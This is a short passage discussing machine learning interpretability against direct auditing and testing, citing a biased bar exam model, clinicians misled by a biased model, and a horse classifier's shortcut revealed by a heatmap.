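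Few patients know how a drug works, but they need evidence that it does. Krishnan argues similarly that people often want interpretability in machine learning as a means to another goal, such as preventing discrimination, and can pursue that goal directly. An auditor who compared the bar exam model's predictions for Black men with those for everyone else would discover the rule in minutes, whereas 83 people who studied the model's explanations did not.

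But the auditor would have to think of comparing those groups. Someone who checked only overall accuracy would see 93.7% and might approve the model. Experts are also unreliable when they verify predictions one at a time, as Jabbour's clinicians in effect did when the biased model misled them. Afroogh and colleagues have organised testing in mind, which should work better because it compares many predictions with known outcomes. But it covers only the conditions testers include, so it can miss a shortcut like the horse classifier's, which a heatmap revealed.
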